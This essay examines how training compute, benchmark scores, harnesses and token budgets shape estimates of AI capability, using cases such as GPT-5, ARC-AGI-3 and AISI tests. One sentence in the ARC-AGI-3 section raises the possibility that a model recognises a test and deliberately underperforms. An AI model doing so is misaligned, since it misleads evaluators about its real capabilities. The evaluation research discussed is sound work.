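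The index and the compute-based estimate would agree perfectly under each of the following benchmark errors. If every benchmark overstated every model by the same amount, b would be too high throughout, but its yearly rise would stay the same. If the benchmarks stretched all differences between models by a third, k and the yearly rise in b would both grow by a third, so their ratio would still give a saving of 6×. An overstatement that grew over time would go entirely into b. If 0.1 of the yearly rise of 0.297 came from inflated scores, the real saving would be exp(0.197 / 0.168), or about 3.2× instead of 5.9×. If benchmarks instead missed another 0.1 units of real improvement each year, the saving would be about 10.6×.

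A gap does appear if b is held at its value from an earlier year. The index then rises above the compute-based estimate by about 0.3 units, or 7 to 9 ECI points, for each year that passes. The usual explanation is algorithmic progress, but here that term covers anything that raises scores without raising measured training compute, including better architectures and cleaner data as well as longer reasoning at test time, training on another model's output, and practice on questions that resemble the test.

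Epoch AI now suspects that most of the saving in training compute comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and prefers the term "software progress". It gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained this way, although developers often don't disclose it. Including the known ones made little difference, giving an estimate of 5× a year.

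Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into those on which at least one major developer had published a score and those on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random splits often produced differences nearly as large. This is mildly reassuring about tuning to specific tests, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects both groups, because training a model on many exam-style questions would probably raise its scores on both.

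In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a larger effect on a similar scale, built from 4,605 scores to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. The scale uses ten anchor benchmarks to link older and newer models. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they work differently for models from different years. Six showed such signs, which is consistent with leaked questions but doesn't prove it. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. Under the most cautious treatment, the change was smaller and could have been chance. The saving of 6× a year also depends on the distances between models, not just their order, so a plausible ranking gives it little support.

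### Practice on the test task

The best test of the label comes from a study of somewhat older models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked how much of newer models' advantage at equal compute would remain if every model had the same training on the test task. They define this as using knowledge of the kind of task when preparing the training data, for example by including question-and-answer exercises. They distinguish it from training on the test's own questions and don't regard it as cheating.

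They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. All were base models, meaning models without later fine-tuning into assistants. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices, by fitting

accuracy = r + s × max(0, log F − e) + θN

where r is the accuracy of guessing, e is the point at which scores start to rise with compute, and s is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

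Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less. Afterwards, newer models led by half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models given this training scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it.

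Some of the evidence makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the evaluator normally checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, rather than asking it to pick a lettered option. In this format, newer models had almost no advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they switched MMLU from multiple choice to the other format, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than one. Models that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer models probably led because they were better at multiple choice.

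This complicates estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on such tests. Epoch AI cites gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with the same training compute, and derives a compute saving of 2–5× a year. Some of that difference may come from familiarity with the test format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when models had equal practice, progress since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size on MMLU, with a similar reduction on GSM8K.

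It would be a mistake to divide current estimates by six, because the study covers a short period and mostly base models. The same pattern appeared in 36 fine-tuned models and on five other benchmarks, but this doesn't establish how much practice contributes to the scores of the reasoning models that have led the ECI since late 2024. The value of practice also depends on the test. Getting better at choosing between lettered options is of little use outside an exam, but a model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics examples may have learned some mathematics. Someone who needs problems solved would count that as a gain in capability, even though it came from data rather than a better algorithm.

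Newer models can also need less computation to run, an improvement that neither the score nor the training compute reflects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, with similar training compute. The smaller model needs only about a ninth as much computation for each token generated.

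## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a higher score from less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, so most people expected GPT-5 to need an enormous training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. It still scores much higher on benchmarks, so ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order.

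### How much compute each model used

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI gives no FLOP count for either model in its article and says only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more.

The evidence on GPT-4.5's training compute is fairly direct. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the low values give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high values 5.7 × 10²⁶. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the newsletter writer tmychow, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶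 FLOP.

Epoch AI also maintains a list of large models, which puts GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch seems to have estimated this from benchmark scores, by finding how much compute other models needed to score as well. When Epoch tests the method on models whose compute is known, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A compute estimate derived from benchmarks also can't show whether compute and benchmarks disagree.

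The evidence that GPT-5's training run was smaller is less direct. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, as on post-training, which covers everything afterwards. New post-training methods for reasoning models arrived around September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train matches an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

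Epoch thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too many experiments and too much time. OpenAI was short of time because of competition. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and considered this a disaster.

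This argument rests mostly on what OpenAI had reason to do, so it could be wrong, but it fits the wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 also stayed under that level, it used at most about half the low figure for GPT-4.5.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

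### The size of the gap

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their capability scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. The difference of 0.56 is about a year of progress at the frontier, or 13 to 16 ECI points. Under their equation linking capability to compute, it is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.56/k). They don't publish this conversion, but it follows from their figures.

| Source of k | k | Extra compute worth 0.56 units |
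|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16× |
| Average of the Llama families | 0.168 | 28× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 106× |

With unchanged algorithms, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's score, with a wide range around that number. The difference in efficiency is larger if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If it used half as much, the difference would be 56 times, and a compute-based estimate that takes GPT-4.5 as its reference would put GPT-5's score at about 1.97, which is 0.68 units too low.

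The usual rate of algorithmic progress is too slow to explain how GPT-5 scored higher with less training compute. At 6× a year, the six months between the two releases account for a factor of 2.4. The relevant gap may be longer, because Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's training ended around September 2024, but even a full year would account for only 6×.

Some of the gap exists because GPT-4.5 is a weak reference, although it gained about as much as expected from its extra compute. When tmychow extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models, GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, ten times GPT-4's compute should raise a model's score from 1.60 to 1.99, and GPT-4.5 reached 2.09. But nearly two years had passed since GPT-4. At the frontier's rate of 0.297 units a year, better methods should have added about another 0.57, bringing the expected score to about 2.56. GPT-4.5 got little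 of the improvement that other developers, and OpenAI itself with o1, were getting from new methods. Every model that advanced the frontier on this scale from October 2024 onwards was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 wasn't one.

Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 suggests the same thing. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scores 2.51. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is probably several times GPT-5's total.

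### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems in steps and reaching correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score by the same amount. Epoch fits an S-curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's ordinary models and finds the compute at which that curve reaches the reasoning model's score. It then divides that figure by the training compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

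The gain on GPQA Diamond is about 9× for o1 over its likely base, GPT-4o. Estimates for several model pairs on three science and mathematics tests range from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The extra training probably used less than 20% of the original compute. GPQA Diamond scores tend to rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so spending that 20% on more pre-training would have added about one point. GPT-4o scored 48%, and o1 at its high setting scored 77%.

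Part of this gain comes from the extra test-time compute that reasoning models use. Epoch tried to separate the effects of training and test-time compute with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Assuming this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, the two contribute about equally. Because the factors multiply, an even split of a 10× gain is a little over 3× from each. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, which takes extra compute on every question.

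A gain of 10× leaves a factor of about three of the 28× unexplained, or six if GPT-5 used half of GPT-4.5's compute. Better data and other improvements over six months to a year could plausibly account for the rest. However, the estimates are too rough for this agreement to be strong evidence, and Epoch itself calls several features of its method suspicious.

The gain also varies a lot by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Reasoning helps most where answers are easy to verify, and benchmarks tend to consist of such questions. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The 0.56-unit difference may therefore overstate how much better GPT-5 is for someone who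 mainly wants help writing letters, even though training compute badly understates its improvement on the benchmarks.

### Compute that the count leaves out

A model's training compute can also look low because the developer used some of the compute on another model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, this process uses compute in three ways: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs. Rules based on compute typically count only the student's training. Distillation is an ordinary practice among large developers. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from the much larger Behemoth.

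Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, raises the same problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training did, an unusually high share. Kimi K2's developers also had models build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also train reward models, which judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and this compute usually goes uncounted too.

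These omissions could matter for GPT-5. Epoch counts pre-training and post-training compute but excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, though it acknowledges that a large model could plausibly write training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, and the count included GPT-4.5's own training, GPT-5's total would necessarily be higher than GPT-4.5's. There is no public evidence on whether it did. One model can also generate training data for many others, so adding all of its training compute to each of their totals would count the same compute more than once.

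### Compute thresholds in law

A regulator who sets a compute threshold is using training compute to estimate capability, so errors like this one affect which models the rules cover. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Based on the estimates above, that threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 and quite possibly missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

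OpenAI's small reasoning models are a harder case for the EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI judges that o4-mini probably took less than that to train, because the model is small. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o4-mini scores 2.47 at its high setting, well above GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-4 (1.60), which are both probably over the limit. The scale may overstate o4-mini's capability, because it favours tasks that reasoning models do best. The training compute counted under the Act may also be higher than Epoch's estimate, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

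Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds only as a first filter, which doesn't require compute to rank models accurately. The amount of training compute is available before there is a model to evaluate, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the thresholds mainly burden well-funded firms.

Two of their supporting arguments now look weaker. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was worth a factor of 28 or more in compute within about a year. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little, at most about 14% as much in the ordinary cases they knew of. But reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's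 score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

Epoch AI argues that the usual count of training compute may cover less and less of what makes models capable. Regulators could account for better pre-training algorithms by updating the compute threshold from time to time, but that is probably not enough when the kinds of training are also changing. A lower threshold would cover more models like o4-mini, but also many weak models and small developers. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a closer proxy for risk, though much harder to measure. It multiplies training compute by a factor for better algorithms and data. For GPT-5, regulators would have to derive that factor from its benchmark scores, and once they had those scores they would no longer need the proxy.

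Epoch would still keep compute thresholds, because it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. It recommends adding evaluations and rules for particular uses or whole organisations. That seems right for GPT-5, which probably exceeds the EU's limit, but the limit is a much less reliable reason to leave a model like o4-mini unexamined.

### The closed models of 2026

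Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every few months. This adds little while reasoning training is 1% of the total, but after two such increases it uses as much compute as pre-training, and further growth requires more total compute. If so, developers had only a short period in which they could gain this much from so little extra compute.

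GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, but no public estimate of its training compute appears to be good enough to check the prediction. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run of the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud each took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months. Other commenters dispute the assumptions about model size and number format.

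Estimates of a company's total hardware are better but don't show how much of it went into one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, shared among research, training and serving customers. A tenth of that fleet, running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, would supply about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and half the fleet would supply about 2.7 × 10²⁷. At the average k, this fivefold range corresponds to 6 to 8 ECI points, while only two points separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 therefore can't be repeated for today's leading models.

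## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, ran the same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Its training compute is unknown but was the same in both cases, so a compute-based estimate can't explain the difference.

### A test of unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games and held back 110. It uses 55 of the held-back games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial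 models.

The score depends on how many moves the model makes. For each level that it completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves made by a typical successful human player and a is the number made by the model. If the human figure is 10, a model that makes 20 moves gets 25%. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating people, gives later levels more weight, and stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. A harness that helps it remember and plan can therefore raise the score considerably.

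When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

### The results of 3 September 2026

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games at six settings, which control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
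|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters, because the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use the max setting. The best Provider Adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and also cost less, at about $340 a game compared with about $470 if each run covered all 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they finished.

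The harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness must resend whatever the model needs for its next move. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The adapter also uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it.

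An odd result in the Standard scores may reflect this difference. Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to none as it did at the low setting. One guess is that it wrote more of its thinking into the visible notes when it had no private reasoning to lose.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across models because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, should solve the games with that interface.

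Many reports ignored the difference between harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that they compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW had also published the mismatched comparison.

According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. But OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra the best model his organisation has ever tested.

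### Whose capability is it?

OpenAI had already argued that the official harness understated what its models could do. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examine GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

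Bigio and Sanders switched on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Bigio and Sanders don't give separate scores for the two settings, so the contribution of each is unclear.

ARC Prize had reasons to distrust harnesses. It had shown that a harness replaying recorded human games can score 100% on the public set, which proves nothing about the model. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could read the games, but that success with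 a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but considered it tolerable as long as they report the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. Its testing policy describes the two harnesses as answers to "different evaluation questions".

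The higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do in use, at least on tasks like these. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about the games, and OpenAI's customers can use both. The human testers could also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness therefore understates what Astra can do in use, because it does not meet the assumption of full elicitation.

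The objection is that remembering well is part of the ability ARC Prize wants to measure. The Standard harness lets a model write down what it has learned, and Astra made much better use of this than Sol did. A model that takes better notes might need little help from the adapter. TNW also argues that the 99.9% score was achieved by an assembled system, not by the model on sale. That seems too strict for a customer who can buy the model and its software together, but it is a fair warning to a developer who plans to use the model with different software.

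It's also getting harder to separate a model's ability from the contribution of its tools. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. But the harness only gave Astra a place to run programs it had written itself. ARC Prize also expects developers to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as it says happened when step-by-step prompting led to OpenAI's o1.

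A better harness can't fix every low score, because a model might recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on this possibility.

### How much other harnesses help

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5's score also jumps, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, with the company's open-source agent software. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. If these results hold up, Astra's 99.9% doesn't show that it is better at the games than Opus 5, since the older model can also get close to the maximum with enough help.

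Adding software doesn't reliably raise the score, though. In *Continual Harness*, Karten compared two harnesses on the public games, using the same model and interface. Both harnesses revise the model's skills as it plays. Continual Harness scored 20.54% for $774, while Hermes scored 8.25% for $5,674. Karten attributes most of Continual Harness's advantage to using fewer moves.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows an even wider spread on the public games. OpenClaw, which ARC Prize adapted to provide memory and code execution, scored 5.2% for $2,912. ARC Prize's "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human knowledge built in as possible, scored 95.3%. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working model of the game, scored 38.1% for $18,000. These entries may use different models, so the harness may not explain the whole spread. But OpenClaw's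 score shows that memory and code execution alone don't guarantee a good result.

Extra machinery can be useless. ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning entry in its competition, based on a template for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose best run had all the extra machinery switched off. The entry's author also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the competition score.

Harness results on the public games also can't safely be compared with official scores on the semi-private ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize called them harder in its later testing policy. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the leaderboard. The Decoder's headline comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% therefore mixes two sets of games as well as two harnesses.

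There is less evidence from other kinds of task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran Astra on a set of coding benchmarks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. According to TNW, Astra scored 67, level with Opus 5 and three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra didn't have the kind of lead you would expect from the 99.9%, but nobody can tell how much Codex helped without a second run in a plainer harness.

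### Converting a harness gain into training compute

One way to judge the size of such gains is to ask how much more training would have achieved the same thing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this for improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which appeared earlier in connection with reasoning models. It can be written as

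compute-equivalent gain = F₁ / F₀, where P(F₁) = S

F₀ is the model's actual training compute, S is its score with the improvement, and P(F) is the score expected without the improvement at training compute F.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published methods and ran no experiments of their own. They sorted the methods into five types:

- tool use, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser;
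- prompting methods, which change how the user puts the task;
- scaffolding, meaning software that organises a model's work into steps, much as a harness does;
- solution selection, which generates several answers and picks one;
- data generation, which produces new examples for further training.

Most of the methods improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. These figures are for 2023 models and methods and come from different tasks, so an analyst can't multiply them to estimate what a current model would gain from all five methods.

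Converting a score gain into equivalent training compute is easy when there is a reasonable trend to use. On GPQA Diamond, the science test discussed earlier, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score from 48% to 57%. That 9-point gain is equivalent to 10^(9/12), or about 5.6, times more training compute. A gain equivalent to 20 times more compute would be about 16 points. Both figures assume that this model follows the general trend.

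Near the top of a test, the same calculation becomes almost meaningless. For illustration, suppose ARC-AGI-3 scores follow the S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and capability rises with compute at the average rate for the Llama families, k = 0.168. The compute-equivalent gain is then exp(Δ / ak), where Δ is the change in ln(score / (1 − score)) and a is the slope of the curve. The true slope is unknown, so the table uses two guesses.

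| Change of harness | Score | Gain if a = 3 | Gain if a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% to 38.3% | 16× | 8× |
| Astra, both at max | 62.7% to 98.6% | 1,700× | 260× |
| Astra, best of each harness | 62.7% to 99.9% | 320,000× | 13,000× |

Moving from 98.6% to 99.9% multiplies the answer by about 190 if the slope is 3, and by about 50 if it is 4, but the extra 1.3 points could come from slightly better play in one or two games. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter don't rise steadily with more reasoning, so a difference this small may be chance. The ceiling also hides improvement. At the max setting, Astra made 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average, and a model that needed even fewer could score almost no higher.

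The calculation can also fail at low scores. ARC Prize reports that models without test-time reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, despite years of growth in training compute. If P(F) barely rises, no realistic amount of extra training matches the improvement, and the calculation gives no useful value for the gain.

A compute-equivalent gain can mislead even in the middle of the scale, because extra training usually improves a model at many things, while a harness may improve it at only one. With the Duke harness, the gain for Opus 4.6 would be enormous on one game and 1× (no gain) on the other. A model trained with a thousand times more compute would probably also be better at translation, which nobody would expect from adding the harness. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that different methods help with different tasks, but converting them to one unit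 makes this easy to forget.

Improvements to the model itself can be just as narrow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score with its result on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. An analyst who converted only the ARC-AGI-3 improvement into training compute would expect a much larger gain on Witness than Opus 5 achieved.

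## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

An evaluator can also change a model's score by raising the token budget. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a good solution gets the same zero as one that could not start. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models much larger budgets and measured how far the scores rose, to find out how much tight budgets understate capability.

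### The experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks, each with its own token budget per attempt:

- TerminalBench 2.0, 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer (10 million tokens);
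- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 changes to real software projects (30 million);
- FrontierMath, 12 of its published problems (10 million);
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert-level academic questions (5 million);
- HealthBench Hard, 100 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors (10 million).

A larger budget doesn't help if the model loses track of its work or has to stop at its first answer. So whenever the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, although the attempt ended early if it kept giving the same one. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

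On every benchmark except HealthBench, an attempt counts as a success once the model submits a correct answer, even if it later changes its answer. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the best submission counts there. McFadyen and colleagues plot the average score against the number of tokens used, and under these scoring rules the curve can never fall.

They also reused results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. Ten models tried these with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models tried with up to 100 million tokens.

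### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the token budgets of ordinary tests to say what those tests miss, but 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time instead, and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns, so the researchers looked at how many tokens models in their own tests had used by the time those limits would have applied. This gave a wide range for each benchmark, and they used the top of the range as the baseline for measuring the gain from larger budgets.

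| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

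The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the budget was only 37% above the top of the usual range. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would add about 9 points, nearly as many as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached 10 million tokens, so their scores had not levelled off.

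Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench rose much less with larger token budgets. On HealthBench, increasing the budget more than 600-fold raised the score by a third of a point. Perhaps the models lacked some of the medical knowledge the cases required, and more thinking couldn't supply it. McFadyen and colleagues also mention that GPT-4o-mini, the older and weaker model that marked the answers, may not have been able to recognise further improvement.

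The FrontierMath result is much less certain than the others. The test has 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The spread is about as large as the average gain, which suggests some models hardly benefited.

AISI's blog post about the same research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The Decoder repeated the figure under a headline about standard benchmarks systematically underestimating AI agents. The figure appears to conflict with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two software benchmarks.

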